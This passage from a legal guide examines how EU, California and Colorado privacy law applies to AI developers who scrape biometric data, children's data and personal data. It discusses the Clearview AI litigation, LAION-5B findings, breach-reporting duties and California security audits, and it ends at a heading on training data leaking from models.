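California's definition, in section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, is harder to interpret. It begins with characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish identity. It then gives examples, including images of the face and voice recordings from which a template "can be extracted". Software can extract a template from almost any clear portrait, so if the examples count on their own, nearly every portrait on the web is biometric information. If the opening words limit the examples, a portrait counts only when someone intends to identify people with it.

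The choice between the broad and narrow readings matters a great deal to scrapers, because the CCPA protects even public biometric information if a business collects it without the person's knowledge. On the broad reading, that would include portraits that people posted of themselves. The narrow reading fits the order of the text better. But the act treats biometric information as sensitive only when a business processes it to identify someone uniquely, and that condition would be largely redundant if the definition of biometric information already contained it. A developer should rely on the narrow reading only if it could accept the consequences of that reading being rejected.

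The Colorado Revised Statutes define two terms. A "biometric identifier" is data, such as a voiceprint or facial template, that is generated by measuring or analysing a person's characteristics and can be processed to identify them. "Biometric data" means identifiers that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification. It excludes photographs, voice recordings and any data generated from them, unless the company uses them to identify people. A template made from a photograph for another purpose is therefore a biometric identifier but not biometric data, and several of Colorado's duties still apply to it.

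### Three companies and one photo album

Suppose the open album in the example dataset also contains short videos with sound, and three companies copy all of it. One trains an image generator, one builds a face-recognition service and one sells cloned voices. In the table, each company is assumed to be large enough for the CCPA to cover it.

| Company | GDPR | CCPA | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|
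| Image generator | Personal data, but not biometric data unless the company makes templates | Not biometric information on the narrow reading | Neither an identifier nor biometric data |
| Face-recognition service | Biometric data within Article 9 | Biometric information, and sensitive | Both; the company needs consent first |
| Voice-cloning service | Probably biometric data; Article 9 is arguable | Unclear: the recordings can yield a voiceprint, but the company does not use one to identify people | Probably an identifier; biometric data only if used to identify |

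Training the image generator on captioned pictures does not require a template of anyone's face, but its developer can still create biometric data by accident while cleaning the dataset. Software that blurs faces only has to locate them. But if someone sends in a portrait and asks the developer to remove every other picture of them, the developer would have to make a template of each face in the dataset and compare it with the portrait. This comparison is identification, and Article 9 of the GDPR has no general exception for good intentions. A removal form that asks for web addresses avoids the problem, though it misses pictures the person does not know about.

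The face-recognition company has almost no lawful option in the EU or Colorado because it cannot get consent in time. The Article 9 exception for data that people have manifestly made public also fits poorly, since the company itself made the templates from pictures that the album's owner published.

Voice cloning is the hardest of the three to classify. A cloning system stores a speaker's voice as numbers from which it can generate new speech, and numbers precise enough to imitate a voice will often be precise enough to recognise it. The company can argue that its purpose is imitation rather than identification. A regulator could answer that customers buy a clone so that listeners will take it for a particular person. The company's argument is closer to the wording of Article 9, which concerns the purpose of the processing, not what listeners later conclude. But winning that argument might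 not help the company much, because the EDPB has already concluded that a voice-generation developer without safeguards cannot rely on legitimate interest.

In Colorado, the same company would have to treat its stored voices as identifiers. Letting customers download the file that contains a voice would probably count as selling an identifier, which the state prohibits. Delivering only the finished audio would be safer.

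### Colorado's 2024 amendment

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024) added these rules to the Colorado Privacy Act, effective 1 July 2025. Legislators reasoned that a person can replace a stolen identity number but not a face. The amendment covers retention as well as collection, so a company that made biometric templates in 2023 and still stores them must comply.

The Colorado Privacy Act covers companies that hold even one biometric template, under a clause that does not repeat the general requirement to do business in Colorado or target its residents. Read literally, the clause applies to a firm anywhere that holds a Coloradan's faceprint, although a court might well require some further connection with the state.

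A company that controls even one identifier must adopt a written policy containing a retention schedule, a plan for responding to security incidents and guidelines for deletion. It must publish the policy, apart from the incident plan and any policy that concerns only its own staff. The guidelines must require deletion by the earliest of these dates:

- when the company has achieved its initial purpose for collecting the identifier;
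- 24 months after the person last interacted with the company;
- at most 45 days after a review, held at least once a year, finds that the company no longer needs the identifier, with up to 45 more days if the work is complex.

The 24-month limit does little to restrain a scraper, because the people in its dataset have never interacted with it. Under the purpose limit, a developer that makes templates only to train a model has arguably achieved its purpose when training ends, and should delete them then. But a company that sells searches of a face database can argue that its purpose never ends.

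Before collecting a biometric identifier, a company must tell the person that it is collecting it, why, how long it will keep it, and whether a processor will receive it. According to Byte Back, Rule 6.12 allows a company to put this notice in its general privacy policy, if people can easily find the section, and to link to it from its homepage. A scraper could publish such a notice without contacting anyone. It would find it harder to get consent, which the amendment requires before a company collects biometric data. A company that never uses its templates to identify people could argue that it needs only the notice.

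Colorado's limits on trade in biometric identifiers are unusually strict. A company may not sell, lease or trade an identifier with anyone. The statute makes no exception for sales with consent, and it takes precedence over Rule 7.02, which Byte Back reports calls for consent before a sale. A company may disclose an identifier without payment if the person consents, to a processor that needs it for a purpose the person agreed to, or in a few other cases. It may buy an identifier only if it pays the person concerned, has their consent and is not providing them with a product or service in connection with the purchase. A developer therefore cannot lawfully buy a set of Coloradans' faceprints from a broker. It can buy photographs, which are not identifiers, but the same rules apply once it makes templates from them.

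People can also ask a company where it got their biometric data, why it holds the data and which third parties have received it. This right applies mainly to companies above size thresholds like those in the general act, so a small scraper with a few thousand faceprints may not have to answer.

The amendment is the first part of the Colorado act to protect people as employees. An employer may make consent a condition of the job for four uses: controlling access to secure places and systems, recording the start and end of the working day, workplace safety, and public safety in an emergency. It may not require consent to keeping biometric data in order to track employees' current location or how long they use an application. For any other use, the employer needs consent that employees can refuse without retaliation, unless someone in that job would reasonably expect the use.

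An AI company that wants to train a speech model on its office staff's voiceprints would therefore have to ask their permission and accept a refusal, but a voice actor hired to record training material could reasonably expect this use. The statute defines a biometric identifier by reference to a "consumer", a word that excludes employees elsewhere in the act. A 2025 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's rules removes this mismatch by using "individual" instead.

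### Training that triggers a risk assessment in California

California does not require consent specifically for biometric training, though its rule on unexpected uses may require it. Since January 2026, its regulations have required businesses to assess the risks before processing personal information for certain kinds of training. Regulation 7150 covers training a facial-recognition or emotion-recognition system, or any other technology that verifies identity or that identifies or profiles people from physical or biological characteristics. It also covers training automated systems that make significant decisions about people. One of its examples is a company that extracts faceprints from photographs to train its own facial-recognition technology.

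The trigger is broader than the definition of biometric information because it depends on what the business intends to train and covers any personal information used for that training. A company that trains software to judge mood from facial expressions must write an assessment even if it never makes a face template. A business also "intends" a use if it permits others to use the technology that way or advertises it for that use. The Texas company's stated purpose rules out identifying people, so training its model would not require an assessment. Training would require one if the CCPA covered the company and it began offering the model to shops to recognise returning customers.

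The exclusion for publicly available information leaves an odd gap. If biometric information is read narrowly, portraits that people openly post of themselves are not personal information, so a company that trained an emotion detector only on those portraits might not have to carry out the assessment. A face-recognition company would still have to, because its templates remain personal information.

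Drafts from late 2024 would also have covered training systems capable of generating deepfakes, and generative models in general. The California privacy agency dropped both, so neither the image generator nor the voice-cloning service needs an assessment just for training its model. The cloning service might still need one if it makes a voiceprint of each customer to check that they are cloning their own voice. That would be processing biometric information to identify someone, which counts as processing sensitive information and is a separate trigger for an assessment.

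### Clearview AI

New York-based Clearview AI has tested the law on biometric scraping more fully than any other company. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025), a decision of the UK's Upper Tribunal, describes its method. Crawlers search the public web for images of faces and copy each one with some accompanying data. Software then assigns each face a vector and stores it in a searchable database of tens of billions of images. The Dutch data protection authority put the figure at more than 30 billion in 2024. When a customer uploads a photograph, the system returns the images with the most similar vectors.

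Each search result links to the page where Clearview found it, so one search can reveal a stranger's name, relationships, and political and religious affiliations, as the US appeals judge Hamilton (2026) observes in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Clearview once had private companies as customers, but since at least 2022 it has served only US government agencies and their contractors, according to the same opinion. The British litigation, however, concerns its work for foreign states in general.

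The data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French order. As far as is publicly known, Clearview has paid none of these fines. It has no office in the EU, and it called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, and in October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers.

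Clearview contested the British fine of £7.5 million and the accompanying order to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, notes that the company has no presence in the UK and no British police customers. In October 2023 a tribunal annulled the fine. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that the tribunal thought the GDPR did not apply because Clearview served only law enforcement and security agencies outside the UK and EU, and their contractors.

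The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. It held that the GDPR's exclusion for activities outside EU law covers matters that member states have reserved to themselves, and does not extend to a private company just because its customers are foreign states. It also read "monitoring" broadly, so that automated collection, sorting and storage can qualify if someone may later use the data to profile people, even if nobody is watching at the time. The GDPR can also reach a company outside Europe whose processing relates to monitoring that its customers carry out. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified, which no tribunal has yet done.

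Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025), and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). The claim about deletion is plausible because a photograph rarely shows where its subject lives, and a company that cannot tell which people are UK residents may have to delete far more than their pictures.

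Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator, told the court that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself monitors people, because the company does not claim immunity for its own activities. Rijo (2026) points out in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that this summary of the case comes from an opponent of Clearview. The court had announced no judgment by early December. Its decision will not bind EU courts, but the appeal concerns the reach of the EU regulation as well as the British one, according to Crane (2026) in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*.

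In the United States, private lawsuits have done more than regulators to change the business. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Under a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview may not give private parties access to its database unless it complies with that act.

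In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it promised the class the value of a 23% stake in the company, which the lower court put at about $51.75 million. A federal appeals court set the settlement aside on 13 July 2026. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one, but nobody had negotiated solely for the last group. Hamilton saw nothing inherently wrong with paying the class in equity or leaving Clearview free to continue. The mediator had attested that the company could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars, which suggests that it could not have paid the European fines in full even if it had wanted to.

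### How far the Clearview decisions reach

Making face templates from strangers' photographs in order to identify them almost certainly breaches the GDPR, even if the photographs are public. Regulators in four EU countries agreed on this, but courts have barely examined their reasoning, because Clearview appears to have challenged only the British fine, and that dispute has so far been about jurisdiction.

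The Clearview decisions are much weaker evidence against an image generator. Clearview keeps a vector for every face and sells the ability to look people up, while a developer that trains on photographs without making templates does neither. A regulator objecting to the generator would have to rely on the ordinary rules, such as those on legitimate interest and data minimisation. A developer that made a face index to clean its dataset would be harder to distinguish from Clearview, and should delete the index as soon as the cleaning is done.

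The Upper Tribunal's reading of monitoring could matter to developers with no European customers. Crawling pages for a general text model still seems to fall outside it, since the developer does not collect them to profile anyone. A developer that supplied its model or dataset to a firm that profiles Europeans would have a weaker argument that the GDPR does not apply, because its own processing might then relate to that firm's monitoring. This question does not affect the Texas company, which the GDPR already covers. The company also could not respond to fines as Clearview did, because an order to stop using its model in the EU would threaten its sales there.

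Nobody has tested Clearview's practices against the CCPA or the Colorado act in court. The Californian claims in the class action relied on other laws, including the state's constitutional right to privacy. Hamilton said the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate, but he was reviewing a settlement, and Colorado's amendment was not at issue. Clearview is also a poor guide to how the Colorado act would apply to other companies, because it has government customers and the act has public safety exceptions that a company selling face searches to shops could not easily use.

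For a developer in the United States, the Illinois act may be the greater financial risk, because individuals can sue under it. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case about scanning faces in its users' photographs.

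## Handling children's data

The example dataset's news pages and photo album include children, and the school club's page may show only children. None of the three laws bans training on children's data outright. Each sets ages below which extra duties apply, but most of those duties in the two US laws depend on what a company knows about a person's age, and a company that scrapes data seldom knows this.

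### The age lines

The GDPR does not define a child, though regulators generally mean anyone under 18. A child's interests weigh more heavily than an adult's in the balancing test for legitimate interest. Under Article 8, an online service that relies on consent and is offered directly to children needs a parent's permission for users under 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. Germany has kept 16, France chose 15 and Spain 14. Article 8 does not apply to scrapers that rely on legitimate interest, so the limits on scraping a child's data do not loosen at 16.

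California lets businesses sell an adult's personal information unless the adult opts out, but they need an opt-in before selling the information of anyone they know is under 16. The opt-in must come from the young person at ages 13 to 15 and from a parent below 13. Since January 2026, the state's regulations have also treated personal information as sensitive when a business knows it is about someone under 16. The main effect for developers is that processing this information triggers a risk assessment.

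Colorado has one line at 13 and another at 18. The second comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-041* (2024).

| Law | Age | What it triggers | When it affects a scraper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 6 | Under 18 | More weight for the child's interests | Whenever a child's data is in the crawl |
| GDPR, Article 8 | Under 16, or as low as 13 | Parental consent to online services | Hardly ever |
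| CCPA | Under 16 | Opt-in before sale, or sharing for advertising | If it sells the dataset and knows the age |
| CCPA regulations | Under 16 | Sensitive status and a risk assessment | If it knows the age |
| Colorado act | Under 13 | Parental consent before processing | If it knows the age and meets the size test |
| Colorado act, SB 24-041 | Under 18 | Duty of care and limits on use | If it offers an online service to known minors |

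Publicly available information falls outside all the US rows.

### What counts as knowing someone's age

The GDPR protects children whether or not the controller knows their ages. In California, a business that wilfully disregards someone's age counts as knowing it. Colorado's SB 24-041 also covers wilful disregard, and Colorado has explained what that means in more detail than California has.

In October 2025 the Colorado Department of Law adopted Rule 6.13, which lists three factors that may show wilful disregard:

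- the controller directly received credible information from the person or a parent, such as a date of birth entered at sign-up;
- the controller intentionally directed its website or service to minors, as shown, for example, by marketing to "teens" or by evidence that minors make up most of the audience;
- the controller categorised the person as a minor for marketing or advertising.

The list is not exhaustive and no factor is decisive, so the attorney general has to consider all the circumstances. The rule does not require a company to check ages, or to collect or combine data that it would not handle in the ordinary course of business. The provision on collecting and combining data answered an objection from small firms. According to *Colorado's Updated Privacy Rules Show How to Balance Online Safety with Innovation* (2026), by the trade group ACT | The App Association, the draft's example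 of an age written in a profile could have forced businesses to monitor their users' profiles constantly.

The factors fit a service with accounts much better than a crawler. A company that copies a forum post beginning "I'm 14 and my parents are splitting up" has received nothing directly from the author. The second factor concerns the audience of the company's own service, not of the sites it copies. But because the list of factors is open, an attorney general could still argue that a company ignored obvious signs of children's data if its crawl log showed 200,000 pages from a forum with "teen" in its address. A published list of scraped sites, which European regulators recommend, would also provide such evidence.

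Another change between the drafts helps developers that filter for age. The July 2025 draft would have counted categorising someone as a minor for "internal business purposes", including labelling children's pages only to remove them. The October version dropped those words. The label may still amount to actual knowledge, so developers should delete a page as soon as their software labels it.

Rule 6.13 interprets only SB 24-041, and the older duty towards a "known child" under 13 has no such list. Rule 7.06, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Code of Colorado Regulations*, requires a parent's consent before a controller collects or processes personal data "from" a known child. Read literally, that wording doesn't cover a photograph of the child that a teacher posted. But the statute's consent clause refers to data "concerning" a known child, so a company that relied on the rule's narrower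 wording would be taking a risk.

A company that never checks its crawl for children's data can have fewer duties in Colorado and California than one that checks and leaves some of it in. The prohibition on wilful disregard limits this advantage, but it works poorly for pages that nobody would expect the company to read.

### Whether SB 24-041 reaches a scraper

Under SB 24-041, in force since October 2025, a controller must take reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to minors, which includes foreseeable risks of reputational injury, exposure in a data breach and offensive intrusion into their private affairs. Unless the minor consents, or a parent does for a child under 13, it may not:

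- process a minor's data for targeted advertising, sale, or profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects;
- use the data for purposes incompatible with those it disclosed at collection;
- keep the data longer than the service reasonably requires;
- use design features that significantly prolong a minor's use of the service;
- collect a minor's precise location, unless the service needs it and meets further conditions.

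It must also carry out a data protection assessment if the service poses a heightened risk to minors.

These duties apply only if the controller offers an "online service, product, or feature" to someone it knows, or wilfully disregards, is a minor. Scraping a child's photograph from the web does not offer the child any of these. A company that scrapes the web and sells its model only to adult businesses is therefore very probably outside SB 24-041, even if its data includes many children. Sidley's *Colorado Finalizes Privacy Act Rules*, a law firm's summary, describes the same scope, adding only the processors that work for covered controllers.

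A developer that knows teenagers use its chatbot faces more legal risk. Once a controller offers a service to one known minor, the act restricts how it processes "a minor's personal data", without specifying that this must be the same minor. Read literally, the limits on purpose and retention would therefore cover children in the training data who have never used the chatbot. The developer could respond that the act refers throughout to a service and its users, and ties retention to what is needed "to provide" the service. A court would probably accept this, since a training dataset has no users to ask for consent. But the duty of care is harder to limit to users, because the act refers to harm "to minors" in general. If the chatbot repeats a schoolgirl's address from a scraped page, the service itself has caused the harm.

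Until 31 December 2026, prosecutors must allow 60 days to fix a breach of these provisions before they sue. Because this rule governs what prosecutors do before suing, a breach in November 2026 could apparently lead to a lawsuit in January with no warning. Six months after the act took effect, BCLP's *Colorado's Children's Privacy Amendments* (2026), another law firm's review, found that regulators had paid these provisions little attention.

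### Children's photographs in scraped datasets

The best-known evidence concerns LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned web images that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. Developers used versions of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states in the dataset, and the next month it reported 190 of Australian children. Captions or web addresses often included the children's names. In one case, the caption and the data stored with a photograph of a newborn revealed the baby's name and the hospital where she was born.

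Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 images, for the Brazilian report. A random sample of that size would be very unlikely to include 170 children from one country, so the researchers probably searched for them. The finding proves that the dataset contained such pictures, but not how many.

LAION confirmed that the Brazilian photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photographs off the internet. That advice doesn't help families who don't know the dataset exists, and many of the pictures came from pages that other people ran.

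In December 2023, researchers at Stanford identified links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION's dataset of image links, and LAION withdrew the whole dataset. It released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists kept by child-protection organisations. Neither step affected copies that others had already downloaded, or models they had already trained.

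The CommonPool audit found many unblurred faces, some of which must be children's, which suggests that the problem was not limited to LAION. Both datasets draw on pages that Common Crawl collected up to 2022, so they are weak evidence of how carefully developers crawl now.

### Finding and removing children's data

The European Data Protection Board expects developers to leave out sites and social networks used mainly by minors. It lists this as a way to minimise data and as a measure for developers that rely on the search-engine reasoning about sensitive data, although Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers sensitive data, does not mention children. A developer that does not exclude these sites therefore weakens its defence on both points.

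The exclusion works for a homework forum or a fan site for a children's game. It misses most of what Human Rights Watch found, because adults run family blogs, school websites and photographers' portfolios, and mostly adults visit them. A developer needs a second list, covering sites about children, such as those of schools, nurseries and youth sports clubs. Some are easy to recognise, since many British school addresses end in sch.uk and many American ones include "k12", but others use ordinary addresses.

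Software can also look for signs of age in the text, such as "I'm in year 8", a date of birth, or a caption that mentions the under-12 team. It will miss children whose text contains no such signs and will misclassify adults who pretend to be younger. A stated age also goes out of date. Someone who wrote "I am 13" in 2012 is now about 27, so the Colorado and California rules on minors probably no longer protect that post. In the EU the author's age at the time still matters because, according to the GDPR's preamble, people may later want to remove what they disclosed as children without fully understanding the risks.

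Estimating age from faces is even less reliable. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best algorithm it had tested on visa photographs was wrong by 3.1 years on average. An algorithm can therefore easily mistake a 17-year-old for a 20-year-old, even in a posed, well-lit portrait, and snapshots on the web are harder to judge. A developer could discard photographs of everyone who looks younger than 25, but would lose many photographs of adults. In Colorado, a company that makes commercially reasonable estimates of its users' ages is not liable for mistakes.

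If the model only has to learn to describe scenes, blurring every face is better than estimating ages, because it doesn't require deciding who is a child and reduces the model's performance only slightly. Captions need separate treatment because a full name and a school identify a child even when the face is blurred.

The company has to rely on removal requests to catch children's data that its filters miss. It should not ask a parent for a birth certificate, and it should expect one request to reveal more than one child. If a mother writes that her daughter is the girl on the left of a team photograph, the company learns that the other ten players are probably children too, and it should remove the whole photograph and its caption.

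### Enforcement on children's data and training

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in April 2025. The authority found that when it blocked the service in February 2023, Luka had not identified a lawful ground for its processing, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no age checks, although Luka said that minors could not use Replika. It also found the age checks that Luka added later deficient.

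The decision mainly concerns a chatbot's users, whereas a scraper has no users whose age it could check. But the authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika, including what data it used and whether it anonymised or pseudonymised them. A finding in that inquiry would be much more relevant to developers that train on conversations with teenagers.

The clearest American cases arose under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers services that collect data from children under 13. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data that its diet app for children had collected without proper parental consent. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its Alexa voice assistant. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely, used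 them to help train its speech recognition, and failed to honour parents' deletion requests.

COPPA generally does not apply to a company that copies pages about children from other people's sites. The WW order still matters to such a company as a precedent for the remedy, because the regulator ordered WW to destroy both the data and what it had built with the data.

### The school club's page

Suppose the club page in the example dataset belongs to a robotics club for pupils aged 11 to 14. The page has a team photograph, a caption with twelve full names, the weekly meeting time and a description of the robot.

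If the school is in the EU, the GDPR applies and the Texas company would struggle to justify keeping the names and faces. The pupils did not publish the page, they could not have expected a model to learn from it, and a stranger could use the meeting time to find them. The company's stated purpose does not require these details. It could keep the description of the robot, but separating that from the rest is hardly worth the effort for one page, so it should exclude school sites by address.

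If the school is in California, the CCPA applies only if the company bought the crawl and met the threshold, and the page is not publicly available information. In that case, an employee who read the page in a sample would know that the pupils were under 16, and that knowledge would make their information sensitive. The company could then sell the dataset with the page in it only if the pupils aged 13 or over, and the parents of the younger ones, had opted in.

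If the school is in Colorado, the company is too small for the parental-consent rule to apply. SB 24-041 has no size test, but the page alone does not bring the company under that law because the pupils are not its customers. If the company learned that teenagers were using its model, it would owe them a duty of care and need to check whether the model could repeat details it had no reason to keep, such as the names, faces or meeting place of a club.

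## Securing the dataset and the trained model

If filters miss a pupil's name, a stranger could still obtain it by copying the stored dataset, or the trained model could repeat it in an answer. All three laws require companies to secure personal data, but their wording fits the theft of a file better than disclosure in a chatbot's reply.

### The security duties

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to choose measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. Its examples include pseudonymisation, encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular tests of whether the measures work. Section 1798.100 of the California Civil Code requires reasonable procedures against unauthorised or illegal access, destruction, use, modification or disclosure.

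The duty of care in the Colorado Revised Statutes requires controllers to protect personal data "during both storage and use", but only from "unauthorized acquisition". Security practices must suit the volume, scope and nature of the data and the nature of the business. Rule 6.09 also requires controllers to guard against unlawful use and accidental loss, and to oversee their processors' compliance. When choosing safeguards, a controller considers industry standards, the sensitivity, amount and original source of the data, the harm a breach could cause, and the cost.

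The security duties in the two US laws do not cover publicly available information. Under the GDPR, public availability is a weak reason to give data little protection, and it becomes weaker with time. People delete posts and sites close, so a three-year-old crawl holds material that a thief could no longer find online. The crawl also puts everything in one place, where a search for one username takes seconds.

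### Reporting a breach

Article 4 of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach can be accidental, so an employee who leaves a storage folder open to the internet can cause one even if no criminal finds the folder.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It need not tell them if encryption made the data unreadable to whoever obtained it, and it may make a public announcement instead if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. A controller that scraped its data would usually have to make a public announcement,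 because it seldom has people's addresses.

In the United States, separate breach statutes set the notification deadlines. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, and Colorado allows 30 days from when the company determines that one occurred. Both statutes apply only to listed kinds of data, such as a name with a Social Security number, so the theft of ordinary forum posts would not require notice under either.

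The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would bring the GDPR somewhat closer to this. According to Cornelißen, a controller would report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. White notes that reports would go to one national contact point, rather than the single EU-level entry point the Commission wanted. In EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the European regulators favour a higher threshold and a longer deadline, which they expect to reduce paperwork without weakening protection. They also want more harmonisation, because some companies could still have only 24 hours to report the same incident under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

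The regulators' confidence seems reasonable for a shop that loses a customer list, since the shop knows what was on it. A developer that built its dataset by following every link knows much less about what it holds, yet it would decide for itself whether a breach posed a high risk. It might well report the loss of data from a patients' forum but not the loss of a general crawl that includes thousands of posts about people's health.

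### California's cybersecurity audits

From 2027, the CCPA will require some businesses to have their security audited every year. The 2020 ballot measure required the state's privacy agency to write audit rules for businesses whose processing presents a significant risk, according to IAPP's *California adopts cybersecurity audit rule outlining reasonable cybersecurity*. The rules are part of the 2026 regulations, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025).

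According to ZwillGen, a business must carry out an audit if it earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It must also do so if its gross revenue is at least $26.625 million and, in the previous year, it processed the personal information of 250,000 Californians or the sensitive personal information of 50,000. Wilson Elser's *California's CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* adds that households count towards the 250,000. The test is about processing, so scraped data counts unless it is publicly available information.

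The deadlines for California's cybersecurity audits depend on a business's revenue (Alston & Bird, 2026; Data Protection Report, *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements*, 2026).

| Annual gross revenue | Year the first audit covers | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million in 2026 | 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million in 2027 | 2028 | 1 April 2029 |
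| Under $50 million in 2028 | 2029 | 1 April 2030 |

The auditor examines whichever of eighteen parts of the security programme apply to the business. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* lists authentication, encryption, access management, equipment configuration and staff training among them. The auditor may be an employee, but only one who reports to an executive with no responsibility for day-to-day security. The report must identify the evidence, describe weaknesses, set out a plan to fix them and attach a sample of any breach notice that the business had to send to a California regulator. The agency refused commenters' requests to accept existing certificates such as SOC 2, a common audit of service companies, but a business may reuse earlier audit work that meets the same requirements.

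An executive responsible for the audit must certify to the CPPA, under penalty of perjury, that the business completed it and did not try to influence the auditor's decisions. An earlier draft also required a board member to sign off the audit, but the CPPA dropped that requirement.

The list doesn't mention AI models, but the CCPA also covers a model that can output personal information, and the audit concerns how a business protects such information. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask what a developer does to stop its model from repeating training data, and firewall records alone would be little evidence of that.

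The Texas company's revenue of $10 million is too low to require the audit, unless it begins to earn half its income from selling data. It must still maintain reasonable security if it bought its crawled data and the CCPA applies. Audits and risk assessments have separate tests, so a small face-recognition company may have to assess the risks of its training without having to audit its servers.

### Protecting the stored dataset

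A thief who copies the Texas company's raw crawl gets 20 times as many pages with phone numbers as one who copies the cleaned dataset. Until the company deletes the raw crawl, it should store the two separately, with different credentials, and let only the few people who run the filters open the raw crawl.

Raw crawls can also contain working passwords. In February 2025 the security company Truffle Security reported finding 11,908 keys and passwords that still worked in about 400 terabytes of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. Developers had left most of them in the code of their own web pages. Anyone who stores an unfiltered copy of that archive also stores those credentials.

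Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup, and under both the GDPR and the CCPA it can spare a company some of the consequences of a breach. It does little against an attacker who logs in with an employee's stolen password, because the system decrypts the data for any authorised account. Training increases this risk because thousands of processors may need to read the dataset at high speed, and engineers tend to grant broad permissions so that jobs do not fail. Short-lived credentials, read-only access and a log of large downloads limit the damage.

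In June 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI, a supplier that prepares training data for other companies, had kept project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Some files listed contractors' private email addresses. Scale AI stopped its staff from sharing documents publicly, and no regulator is known to have penalised it.

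Mercor, which hires specialists to write and check training data, confirmed in March 2026 that it was one of many companies affected by the compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. Hackers claimed to have taken several terabytes of its data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and contractors brought class actions over the exposure of their personal details. None of these suits is known to have reached judgment.

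The people exposed in both cases were workers, not people described on web pages, and neither case settles what security the law requires for a crawl. But both show why a developer should limit the data its suppliers hold. An annotation firm that needs 5,000 pages should receive only those pages, with the identifiers already removed, and should delete them when the work ends. Under Article 33, the firm must also tell the developer about a breach without undue delay, and the contract should set a deadline well short of 72 hours.

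### What a California breach could cost

California residents can claim statutory damages of $107 to $799 each under section 1798.150 of the state's Civil Code only if a business failed to maintain reasonable security and, as a result, certain unencrypted data was stolen or disclosed without authorisation.

Suppose a developer covered by the CCPA buys scanned application forms to train a model that reads documents. An intruder copies the forms, which include the names and social security numbers of 100,000 Californians. If a court finds the security unreasonable and certifies a class of everyone affected, the statutory damages are:

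- at least 100,000 × $107 = $10.7 million;
- at most 100,000 × $799 = $79.9 million.

Even the minimum exceeds a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 million annually. The court sets the amount based on factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted and the company's assets. If the developer had encrypted 60,000 of the records and the intruder had no key, only the other 40,000 people could claim, and the range would fall to $4.28 million to $31.96 million. Before seeking statutory damages, residents must give the business 30 days to cure the violation, but improving security after the breach does not count as a cure.

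The same claim would probably fail if the intruder had copied ten million ordinary web pages. The statute covers only a person's name combined with an item such as a social security number, a driving licence number, medical information or unique biometric data, or an email address with its password. A footnote to draft regulations by the CPPA (2023) quotes the underlying definition, which excludes photographs unless a company uses or stores them for facial recognition. A stolen copy of the photo album would therefore give nobody a claim, but stolen face templates with names attached could. Posts by "sadie_k" about her diabetes would not qualify either, because they show her username rather than her name.

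A claimant faces further problems even when a page does contain a listed item. The definition excludes information lawfully available from government records, and the CCPA's wider exclusion for publicly available information may cover what people published about themselves. The claimant would also have to show that the developer's poor security exposed data that anyone could already read on the original site. Federal courts also require a concrete injury, which is hard to prove when the leaked data is a copy of a public page.

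These defences do not cover everything in a crawl. Auditors have found social security numbers in a public image dataset. If criminals post a stolen list of names and social security numbers on an open forum, the list is not lawfully public, even though a crawler can collect it. A developer that stored the list unencrypted and lost it in a breach could face a viable claim. The parties would then dispute whether this second leak caused any new harm.

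### How training data gets out of a model

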